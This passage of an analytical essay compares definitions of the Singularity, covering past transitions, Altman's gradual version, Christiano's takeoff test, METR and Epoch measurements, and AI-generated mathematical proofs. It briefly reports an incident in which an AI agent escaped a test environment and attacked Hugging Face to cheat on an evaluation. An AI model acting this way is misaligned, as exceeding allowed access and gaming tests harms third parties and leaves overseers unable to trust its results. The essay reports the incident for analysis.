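A definition that allows slow change may also include changes that have already happened. Sullivan raised this objection in a post to the Extropians list with the subject line "Singularity: been there, done that". "As far as superhuman accomplishments and beings go the Singularity happened already," he wrote. He argued that language, writing, money and law had long ago let people combine into firms that could do what no individual could. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. The head of a company has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions based on more information processing than one mind could do. Sullivan described the market as an ocean of minds that forms huge structures when it needs them, such as the one that sent people to the Moon, and dissolves them afterwards.

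In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) identified the Singularity with the Industrial Revolution and declared it over by the end of 1918. He found all the usual features of a Singularity in that period. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to predict where it would go. Human life changed in profoundly disorienting ways, old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Markets and bureaucracies, which he saw as vast, inhuman systems for processing information, drew in more and more of the world. Shalizi jokingly introduced the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion", but it has a serious point, because none of these features requires a computer.

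The economist Brad DeLong agreed in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). Before 1800, he wrote, the economy looked much the same at the end of any century as at the beginning, and a historian needed perhaps 500 years to see it change. When he republished the post, he dated "the real singularity" to between 1776 and 1914, but the post itself traces the transformation to 2010 and calls the new human world only half-made. This transition already has several proposed endings, which fits Vinge's remark that people might never agree on when a soft takeoff ended.

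In *The Singularity*, the science fiction writer Bisson describes the Singularity as something that happened over one lifetime. He tells of taking his mother for a night drive past the chain stores and neon signs on the bypass around her small town. She sat up and asked, "What happened here?" He answers that the Singularity happened, and that it made a world unrecognisable to his mother, who had seen it begin as a little girl.

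Anyone who thinks the Singularity is still to come has to say what these cases lack. By DeLong's account, the Industrial Revolution changed what most people in the richest societies do all day. If the answer is that even this was too small, a critic can fairly ask how much more change the definition requires. The speed definition has the same problem of setting a threshold.

Irreversibility also does not distinguish a future Singularity from past transitions. Eight billion people could not return to pre-industrial farming without mass starvation. Pre-industrial farming supported populations too large to return to hunting and gathering, so history already contains several Singularities if irreversibility defines one.

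Loss of human control is a more promising criterion. Shalizi would answer that people have already lost control, since markets and bureaucracies treat even the people who make them up "like straw dogs". That is partly true, but governments can still regulate markets and abolish ministries, and they might have no such power over a superhuman machine. However, losing control of something is different from failing to understand it. Anaesthetists control anaesthesia well without a complete explanation of how the drugs remove consciousness, and governments have lost control of inflation whose causes economists understood. A Singularity defined by loss of control would therefore be a third kind, and people might understand every stage of it.

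Defining the Singularity by a limit on what humans can ever understand excludes the past cases more clearly. Bisson's mother could have had her answer in an afternoon, and Vinge thought that Mark Twain would need only a day or two. The 747 is harder to exclude, because no engineer knows all of it. But some engineer understands each part, and it is mainly lack of time that keeps any one of them from learning the rest. Industrial society has produced far more than one person can learn, but humans are apparently able to learn any part of it.

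People who define the Singularity as the point where prediction fails can't use this reply. Hardly anyone in 1750 could have foreseen the world of 1918, and that failure is the first item on Shalizi's list. People who hold this view have to either accept his date or add a condition to their definition.

### Altman's gentle Singularity

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported the idea of a slow Singularity in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He declared that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started, although the world so far seemed much less weird than he would have expected. He predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that each new ability of AI would amaze people at first and then become routine. He wrote that living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable",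 because "the singularity happens bit by bit".

Altman explains this by describing progress as a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical to someone looking forward and flat to someone looking back. This fairly describes any exponential curve at every point. An economist in 1900 could have described steady growth the same way over a longer period, so the description does not explain why the Singularity should be happening now.

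The essay also describes mechanisms that would accelerate progress. AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month, which would be 10 or 120 times the present pace. Robots might run the whole supply chain that builds more robots. By 2035, Altman suggests, the world might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. These changes would be fast, but he expects them mostly to feel gentle, because people adapt to almost anything. His forecast belongs in the fast and intelligible cell of the grid, together with the economy of copied brains. If he is right, the 2030s would count as a Singularity under the speed definition but not under the comprehension definition.

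Altman's phrase "event horizon" adds to the confusion. For Vinge, a horizon marked the limit of what people could know. Altman claims to be past it but goes on to forecast the next ten years, so he probably means a point of no return. Fortune (2025) took him to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported that new research suggested he might be right. Altman was more careful in the essay, where he called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with complete autonomy.

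Bostrom later defended the idea that people might cross the horizon without noticing. He told Business Insider, as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports, that someone who falls into a black hole crosses its event horizon and finds that everything seems the same as before. This comparison makes an uneventful Singularity conceivable, but it isn't evidence that one has begun, because people would also notice no change if there were no horizon.

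### Announcements in 2026

A year after the essay, Altman made the claim more bluntly, saying on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He did not name a start date. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports his view that AI had advanced along an exponential curve with no single tipping point.

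The podcast appeared days after the news that an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was only part of what a Singularity would involve, because the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. Here the models were pursuing a task humans had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test was loss of control, so he and Altman could agree on the facts of the incident and still disagree about the Singularity.

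Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual version with an unmistakable break in Kurzweil's. The contrast is too sharp, because the dates the article gives for Kurzweil's version are about 16 years apart, with human-level AI around 2029 and the merging of humans and machines around 2045. But Quiroz-Gutierrez also points out a weakness in the gradual version. If the Singularity consists of new abilities that soon become routine, its supporters can take every new ability as another sign that it has arrived, so they need to name something that would count against their forecast.

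Other AI leaders were using the word at about the same time, and Shivam's *AI singularity explained* lists several of their statements from 2026. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" and treated current AI agents as a rehearsal for the event. On 22 July, three days before Altman's remark, Elon Musk posted that "We are in the Singularity". Shivam objects that these leaders seem to have departed from a very specific, very old meaning. They do use the word loosely, but the discussion of 1998 shows that it had no single agreed meaning to depart from. Shivam prefers to test whether a machine improves its successor without human direction. That is easier to check than a general claim about the Singularity, but it leaves out the speed of improvement and whether anyone understands the result.

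The Week reports that Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the chief executives had defined their terms. In the same article, the technology executive Robert Szczerba wrote that Altman might be right that a gentler Singularity was under way, but that there was no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. These claims are consistent only because he uses a different definition of the Singularity in each.

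Musk announced the Singularity again on 22 November, four months after his first post. Two days earlier, a researcher at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had worked out with the company's AI model Claude. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk replied to a post about the proof, writing that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcoming readers to the Singularity. The AI scientist Yann LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

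They were arguing about whether superhuman intelligence exists, which is a separate question from either definition. LeCun has a point about breadth, since superhuman intelligence covers most intellectual work and even a great proof is one achievement. If machines pass humans in mathematics decades before they pass them in other fields, the transition may have no clear starting date. The proof is also weak evidence of incomprehensible change, because mathematicians check a proof before accepting it, and if they can follow its ideas as well as its steps, they have understood it.

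Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, warned that AI could soon automate its own research, and that progress might then be too fast for humans to understand or oversee, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He insisted that this path was not inevitable. A slower pace would help here, because the speed of events is what prevents people from understanding them. Wang also warned that an AI 1,000 times smarter than a human would be nearly impossible to control. A slow arrival would give people more time to prepare for such a machine, but would not make it less capable.

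### Christiano's test

Calling a takeoff slow is vague without a measurement. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a test that Paul Christiano proposed. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Christiano expected very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, and he thought that even the weaker kind would noticeably speed up the economy.

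The table shows two economies that both start with an output of 100 and first double within a single year in year five.

| Year | Growth in economy A | Output of A | Growth in economy B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 112 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 20% | 134 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 25% | 168 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 30% | 218 | 6% | 117 |
| 5 | 100% | 437 | 100% | 234 |

Economy A's output has more than doubled by the end of year four, so it passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, and its people have several years of obvious warning. Economy B has grown by only 17 per cent in those four years, so its takeoff is fast and its people have almost no obvious warning.

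The test measures output, which may lag behind technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI drives only one part. If that part starts very small, it may have little effect on total output until it is about to dominate the economy. World output would then jump even though AI had progressed gradually.

A reply posted under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI can fully substitute for human labour and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that year began, AI produced almost nothing, so its growth alone nearly doubled total output over those four years. Ordinary human growth supplies the rest, so output doubles over four years before it first doubles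 in one, and the takeoff counts as slow.

Whether the takeoff counts as fast depends on how quickly AI output grows. If AI output rises tenfold every year and human output by 3 per cent, the whole economy grows by only about 26 per cent in the four years before its first one-year doubling. The takeoff then counts as fast, even if the machines improved only in small steps. The reply puts the dividing line at AI output roughly tripling each year.

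Yudkowsky rejected the view of fast takeoff behind the test. Christiano had described a fast takeoff as growth that jumps from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky replied that he mainly expected growth of about 5 per cent a year until a machine suddenly killed everyone. World output might then never double in a year, and the statistics would show no takeoff. So the test can distinguish between takeoffs that show up in economic growth, but it can miss the most sudden kind.

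Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense is extremely fast by historical standards. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, more than six times the 3 per cent that Hanson used for the world economy. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, output would grow sixteenfold in 15 years. At 3 per cent a year, that would take about 94 years. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, notes that Christiano's slow takeoff ends in hyperbolic growth and that he considers an intelligence explosion "very likely".

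The word "slow" therefore covers very different forecasts. AI Impacts reports that Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, so a transition like the one above would fall between his slow and moderate categories. Vinge would call it soft. Many supporters of the speed definition would call it a Singularity, but passing Christiano's test would not show whether people could understand the machines responsible.

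### What more time can fix

Whether anything belongs in the slow and unintelligible cell depends on why people fail to understand. In the earlier example, a civilisation's output of knowledge doubles every year. It produces 1,023 units in ten years, and people, who can absorb at most 10 a year, fall 948 units behind. If the same 1,023 units arrive evenly over a century, people fall behind by less than a quarter of a unit each year and finish with a backlog of 23 units, which they can clear in a little over two years. If the units are spread evenly over 103 years, people never fall behind.

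A long transition can still leave a large backlog if change outpaces what people can absorb. If people can absorb 10 units of change a year, a century of 20 units a year would leave them 1,000 units behind. Altman's prediction of easy adaptation is plausible when change is slow compared with human learning, because little or no backlog then forms.

If 40 of the 1,023 units are instead beyond a depth limit, people will not understand them whether they arrive over ten years or a hundred. A transition that does not outpace human learning can therefore meet the comprehension definition only if such a limit exists. Without one, people at the end of the sixty years of machine science could learn how every medicine worked, and the scenario would belong in the intelligible column.

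## What counts as evidence under each definition

Most of the measures people use to track AI would not detect a limit on how deeply humans can understand, if there is one, because researchers designed them to track how fast machines improve at work that humans already do. Supporters of the speed definition can therefore learn a good deal from these measures, but supporters of the comprehension definition can learn very little. Evidence about understanding has come mainly from mathematics, where in the autumn of 2026 AI models began to produce proofs faster than people could digest them.

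### Task horizons and capability scores

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the three sets of tasks: small jobs that involve operating software, a broader set of software engineering problems, and research engineering in machine learning. Each model attempts each task about eight times, since it may succeed on one run and fail on the next. METR then fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the model's chance of success is 50%.

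In January, METR (2026) published *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision with more tasks and new testing software. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The doubling time depends on the starting date used to calculate it.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
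| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth faster than exponential would produce a shrinking doubling time, but so would a single step up in the pace around 2024, because each later starting date leaves out more of the slow years. To tell the two apart, one has to see whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at roughly four months, longer than 89 days. So far the figures look more like a single step up than a continuing acceleration, but they are uncertain. METR's January revision alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, without any change in the models.

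Models have since reached the limit of what this test can measure. METR (2026) reported in February that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. By May it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because measurements above that were unreliable with its current tasks. The test can't distinguish a model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 200. If the curve flattens in that range, that isn't evidence that AI has slowed down, and a sudden jump wouldn't be good evidence of an intelligence explosion either.

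The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this by combining many benchmarks on one scale, so harder tests can replace those that models have mastered. Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles it, puts GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. It estimates that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and that it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Here too, the rate of improvement increased and then held steady.

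Whether 14 points a year is fast depends on what a point means. Growth on the index itself is linear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines ability as the exponential of the index, and on that scale a 14-point gain is a 1.2-million-fold increase. Both descriptions fit the same scores. The paper's own test gives the same answer on either scale, but the answer from a Singularity threshold such as "abilities grow a thousandfold in a year" would depend on the scale used.

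Under the comprehension definition, the time horizon has a more basic drawback. METR rates a task by how long it takes people, so someone can do every task that has a measured human time. A model might finish a month of such work in a minute without producing anything people couldn't understand. Horizons could therefore lengthen for decades without providing direct evidence of a limit on what people can understand.

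### Whether AI speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their models to build the next ones, and many people call this recursive self-improvement. As with "Singularity", people define the term in different ways. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham report that some writers use it for any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others only for a process that needs no people. Someone using the first definition can therefore claim recursive self-improvement on evidence that someone using the third would reject.

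In their paper with seven other economists, they look instead for "self-sustaining acceleration". AI abilities would have to grow faster and faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped rising. Whether this happens depends on the product of three quantities:

- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled every year, meaning that the same ability needs a third of the computing power a year later. Research effort has also roughly tripled, so the return is about 1.
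- The response of ability to efficiency. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7.
- The response of research effort to ability, or how much more research a company gets done with a model one point higher. Nobody has measured this directly.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is above 1. The first two multiply to 6.5, so the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research for each point.

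To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that using AI brought about zero gain at the start, and one well-known trial from that period found that it slowed programmers down. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, less than the 15 required. Cunningham and colleagues think four is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

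The paper describes this as a rough calculation, and different inputs easily overturn its result. It also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which Anthropic's reported gain exceeds. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be rising much faster than threefold. If it were rising tenfold while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be 32 per cent. The companies have the figures that would narrow this range, especially their spending on each kind of research input, but have not published them.

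Whitfill and Cunningham say in their note that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which seems right. The available data support a weaker claim, that feedback exists and is getting stronger.

Acceleration in calendar time would not settle the question. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires each system to help produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources, and this must continue through a sequence of systems. According to the paper, progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if enough extra workers join in. A supporter of the speed definition might not care about the difference, since the change is equally fast. But in Good's intelligence explosion, the machines themselves must sustain the progress.

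Direct tests of AI's ability to do research have so far produced less impressive results than the surveys. The Decoder describes METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1 per cent gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, worth some $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The same sum spent on human work should buy a gain of about 4 per cent, but the models made only small contributions.

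*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and proposes a way to measure whether the agent reaches only the low ones, meaning the easy improvements. A robot that reached only the low apples would pick them quickly and then stop, so someone who measured only its first week would mistake the early progress for an explosion. Cunningham and Shetty started from code that people had already heavily optimised, so fewer easy improvements probably remained.

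Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. If software runs at half its possible efficiency, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast. They also find it plausible that AI progress will speed up on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, but hardly change on messier work.

The same research offers some evidence on whether people can keep up. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, and the lines merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. An engineer who once spent an hour a day reading new code would now need eight hours to read it all with the same care. Line counts are a poor measure of useful work, and machines can share the reviewing. Still, if people check less of what they merge, they are building up a backlog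 of unreviewed code, though the figures don't show whether there is a limit to how deeply people can understand.

### Output and productivity

*Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (Pethokoukis, 2026) defines the Singularity as economic growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail. By this standard, it has not happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. That is less than half a per cent a year, while Christiano's four-year doubling requires 19 per cent a year.

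Executives may be poor judges of this, and their expectations rest on the models they have seen. The AI industry's revenue has roughly tripled every year, but as the debate over Christiano's test showed, total economic output can lag behind a sector growing that fast. Flat productivity figures are therefore good evidence that an economic Singularity has not arrived, weak evidence about whether one is close, and no evidence about the limits of human understanding.

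### Proofs that software can check

Mathematics is unusual in that a computer can confirm a result nobody understands. A mathematician or a machine writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier steps.

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI began training a new internal model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, says the model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company released results from the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing power as three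 hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42 per cent, or about 156. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which the reviewers consider normal for frontier work. They very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. But the model had attempted some 4,000 problems and succeeded on about one in eleven, so if failures cost as much as successes, each solution cost about eleven times that.

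Under the speed definition, the release is impressive but incomplete evidence. It shows high output at one moment, but calculating a growth rate requires at least two measurements on the same problems. The success rate was 9 per cent here and 45 per cent in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the two sets of problems were different, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model got worse. The release does fit Finney's old suggestion that a Singularity would appear first in a count of inventions.

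Under the comprehension definition, the relevant evidence is how few people could explain the results. One of the proofs was of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) noted that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her, told him that the paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

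Seven weeks later, the number theorist Dongryul Kim still did not know whether anybody understood one of OpenAI's proofs, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. The proof bore directly on his own research and made it simpler, and he was glad to have the problem solved, but he found that the proof gave no intelligible reason why the result holds.

72news.ru's *FT* (2026), another Russian summary of the report, says the problem is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous question in geometry, and that the proof had not yet been verified.

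OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved part of another famous problem, Yang–Mills, which asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics have a firm mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

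In this case, people can verify the result but can't explain it, and mainly the scale is new. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could work through. Mathematicians complained about the proof but eventually accepted it.

### Secrecy, bad writing and lack of time

People may fail to understand a proof for reasons unrelated to the limits of the human mind. Asking what would remove the difficulty helps to find out which reason applies.

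Publication would remove some of the difficulty in understanding AI results. OpenAI had not released the long Yang–Mills text when the committee gave its verdict, so outsiders could not have understood it, whatever their ability. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports the company's statement that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of them. The advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results. Such secrecy makes a machine look more mysterious than it is and hides how fast it works, which weakens the evidence under both definitions.

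Better writing would remove some more of the difficulty in understanding AI-generated math papers. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper named earlier works without discussing why they were relevant, a fault referees also find in human papers. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that a human had edited one of the October papers for readability.

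The written proof may not be the one that the computer checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, a mathematician who spent September failing to follow the paper was struggling with an argument that the computer had not checked.

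A certificate also covers only the formal statement, so someone has to confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. Lean's standard library, for instance, sets 1/0 equal to 0 for convenience, so a careless statement about division can be provable in Lean but mean something else on paper. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the October statements matched the original problems.

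The time people need to understand the results also matters. The committee announced its verdict on Yang–Mills 15 days after OpenAI's announcement, and reading the whole proof in that time would have meant reading 76 pages a day. If a specialist needed a month to understand each of the 372 families, the October release would take one person 31 years, but 372 specialists could finish it in a month. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the advisory group also called the release the start of a process and said people still needed time to understand the work and fit it into existing knowledge.

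Several details suggest a backlog more than a limit on the depth of human understanding. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own while rumours of the AI proof circulated, so people were also making progress in the area. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". The number theorist Ana Caraiani, Kim's supervisor, sees the proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis as largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. AI can also add to human understanding. Vedomosti reports that the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy credits AI with helping him settle a conjecture he had worked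 on for 40 years.

Evidence for a depth limit would require skilled people to fail repeatedly to understand results that a computer had certified, even with the full proof, a good exposition, years of effort and the chance to question the machine. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major results, which would in effect test this. If the workshops make most of the proofs learnable by a graduate student, the October release will have been a backlog that people needed time to work through. A few persistent failures would not settle the question, because the next workshop might succeed.

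The claims are still too recent to be strong evidence either way. Even the status of the Riemann proof was unclear in late November. Vedomosti described it as still under assessment, though some members of the Lean community had declared full confidence in it. On the same day, 72news.ru repeated a report that researchers had verified it earlier that week.

### Forecast errors

Some people who hold the comprehension definition care more about prediction than explanation, so their natural evidence is a record of failed forecasts. In July 2025, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold that year below 20 per cent, on slightly stricter criteria. A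 month before the result, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that problems of this level were too difficult for AI to solve in real time.

One such miss proves little, since things with a 20 per cent chance happen one time in five. Several misses in a row would be stronger evidence. If forecasters gave a 20 per cent chance to each of five unrelated events and all five happened, either their method was wrong or a coincidence with a chance of about one in 3,000 had occurred.

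Events can still be predictable when a forecasting method is wrong. If forecasters' dates are always two years too late, for example, they can subtract two years from the next one. METR's trend line, which doesn't rely on expert judgement about what is difficult for AI, did well over the same period. METR's researchers wrote that the growth they measured during 2025 was consistent with earlier trends. So in 2025 a simple curve predicted the overall pace, even though an expert's intuition about a particular feat was wrong. Errors would support the comprehension definition if they kept growing after forecasters corrected for their known bias, and if simple trends also failed.

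Forecasting errors are better evidence about speed when they all lean the same way. If forecasts are consistently too late, progress was faster than people expected, though not necessarily fast. OpenAI wrote in September that the pace of its model's progress in mathematics had surprised its own mathematicians. Their inside access makes their surprise stronger evidence than an outsider's would be, but the company published no earlier forecast of theirs to compare it with. Witten has made a prediction that can be tested, if only loosely. He guesses that the remaining half of the Yang–Mills problem is "pretty far off", because the machine has no work like Balaban's to build on there.

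Forecasters are also losing the tests that would show how wrong they were. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI turned to open problems after its models saturated existing mathematics benchmarks. Open problems have no such ceiling, but nobody knows beforehand how difficult they are, so it is hard to say what a good forecast would have been.

### The measurements side by side

| Measurement | Under the speed definition | Under the comprehension definition | What could mislead |
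|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizons | Very fast growth, with a step up around 2024 and no clear acceleration since | Almost nothing, because people can do the tasks | The test's ceiling at about 16 hours |
| Capabilities index | A steady 14 points a year since late 2024 | Almost nothing | The choice of scale |
| AI's effect on AI research | Feedback that is growing but probably falls short of sustaining itself | Signs of a backlog in reading code | Self-reported gains and unpublished spending |
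| Output and productivity | No Singularity so far | Nothing | Long delays before a small sector shows up in the total |
| Certified proofs that few people understand | A burst of results, without a growth rate | Explanation is failing for now | Secrecy, bad writing and lack of time |
| Forecast errors | Progress came sooner than people expected | Prediction is failing only if the errors survive correction | A few memorable misses |

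### Vinge's symptoms

In his 1998 replies, Vinge named some symptoms that would show whether his version of the Singularity was coming. They are worth checking because he chose them long before anyone could know the answer. But he set no thresholds for them, and he called part of his reasoning "more-than-usually-errant speculation".

Vinge also imagined reaching 2050 without a Singularity. He explained this scenario with a made-up principle, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each tenfold improvement in computers would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, and large systems would keep collapsing under their own complexity. Vinge thought this was the more likely future if people continued to build software by deterministic engineering. If they turned to non-deterministic,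 biological methods for the most powerful systems, he would expect the Singularity, and he guessed that within ten or fifteen years animal or biological terms might describe those systems best.

This symptom has clearly appeared. Engineers write a training procedure for a modern AI model rather than the rules it follows. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers in an artificial neural network until the network performs well, and other researchers then try to work out what it has learned. METR's practice of running each task about eight times only makes sense for a system that behaves a little like an animal. But the older kind of engineering is still important. Mathematicians trust the machine's proofs because Lean, an entirely deterministic program, has checked them. Vinge had expected people to accept unpredictable software even where lives depend on it, because it would prove more reliable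 in very large systems.

Murphy's Counterpoint may also still hold, depending on how one measures "effectiveness". The Epoch index rises by about the same number of points each time effective computing power grows by a given factor, which is a logarithmic law. Someone who treats the index itself as effectiveness could say that the Counterpoint holds, while someone who uses its exponential, as Cunningham and colleagues do, would say the opposite. Vinge admitted that his principle was a bungle as stated, since he gave effectiveness no quantitative meaning.

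His next symptom was that the most effective research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists, engineers and other people who speed up growth. The evidence for this is mixed. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for skilled work, that would buy about four hours of a person's time. But the leading laboratories had been doubling or tripling their staff every year up to 2025, which suggests they still needed more talent.

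In mathematics, the shortage seems to have shifted from people who produce work to people who read it. The field waited forty years for more mathematicians like Balaban until a machine took up his programme, and there are now too few people to read what the machines produce. In September, winners of the Fields Medal, the field's most famous prize, warned that ideas conceived by AI would never come fully alive without trained mathematicians to develop them and work them into the subject, Vedomosti reports. A laboratory that wants only certified answers needs fewer such people than before, but one that wants to understand its answers may need more. Whether the symptom counts as present therefore depends on what research is for.

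Vinge's last symptom was true, persistent technological unemployment, which he distinguished from jobs moving to new sectors. The executives' survey shows little sign of it, since nine in ten saw no effect on employment at their firms. Their expectations do point slightly towards it, because if productivity rises by 1.4 per cent over three years and output by only 0.8 per cent, the same firms will need about 0.6 per cent fewer hours of work. Other sectors could easily absorb a loss of that size, and even a much larger one would fit his description only if it lasted for years with no recovery elsewhere.

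## How the definition changes a forecast

A forecast that gives the Singularity a 40 per cent chance means little until someone specifies what would count as the Singularity. Forecasters call this rule a resolution criterion, and its details can change an estimate greatly. For example, a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten considered whether an AI song would reach the top 20 before 2027. The reader wondered whether a song would count if people composed it and an AI only sang it, or if an AI drafted the words and people rewrote them. The reader's estimate ranged from 5 per cent to about 80 per cent, depending on the rule.

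### Writing a resolution criterion

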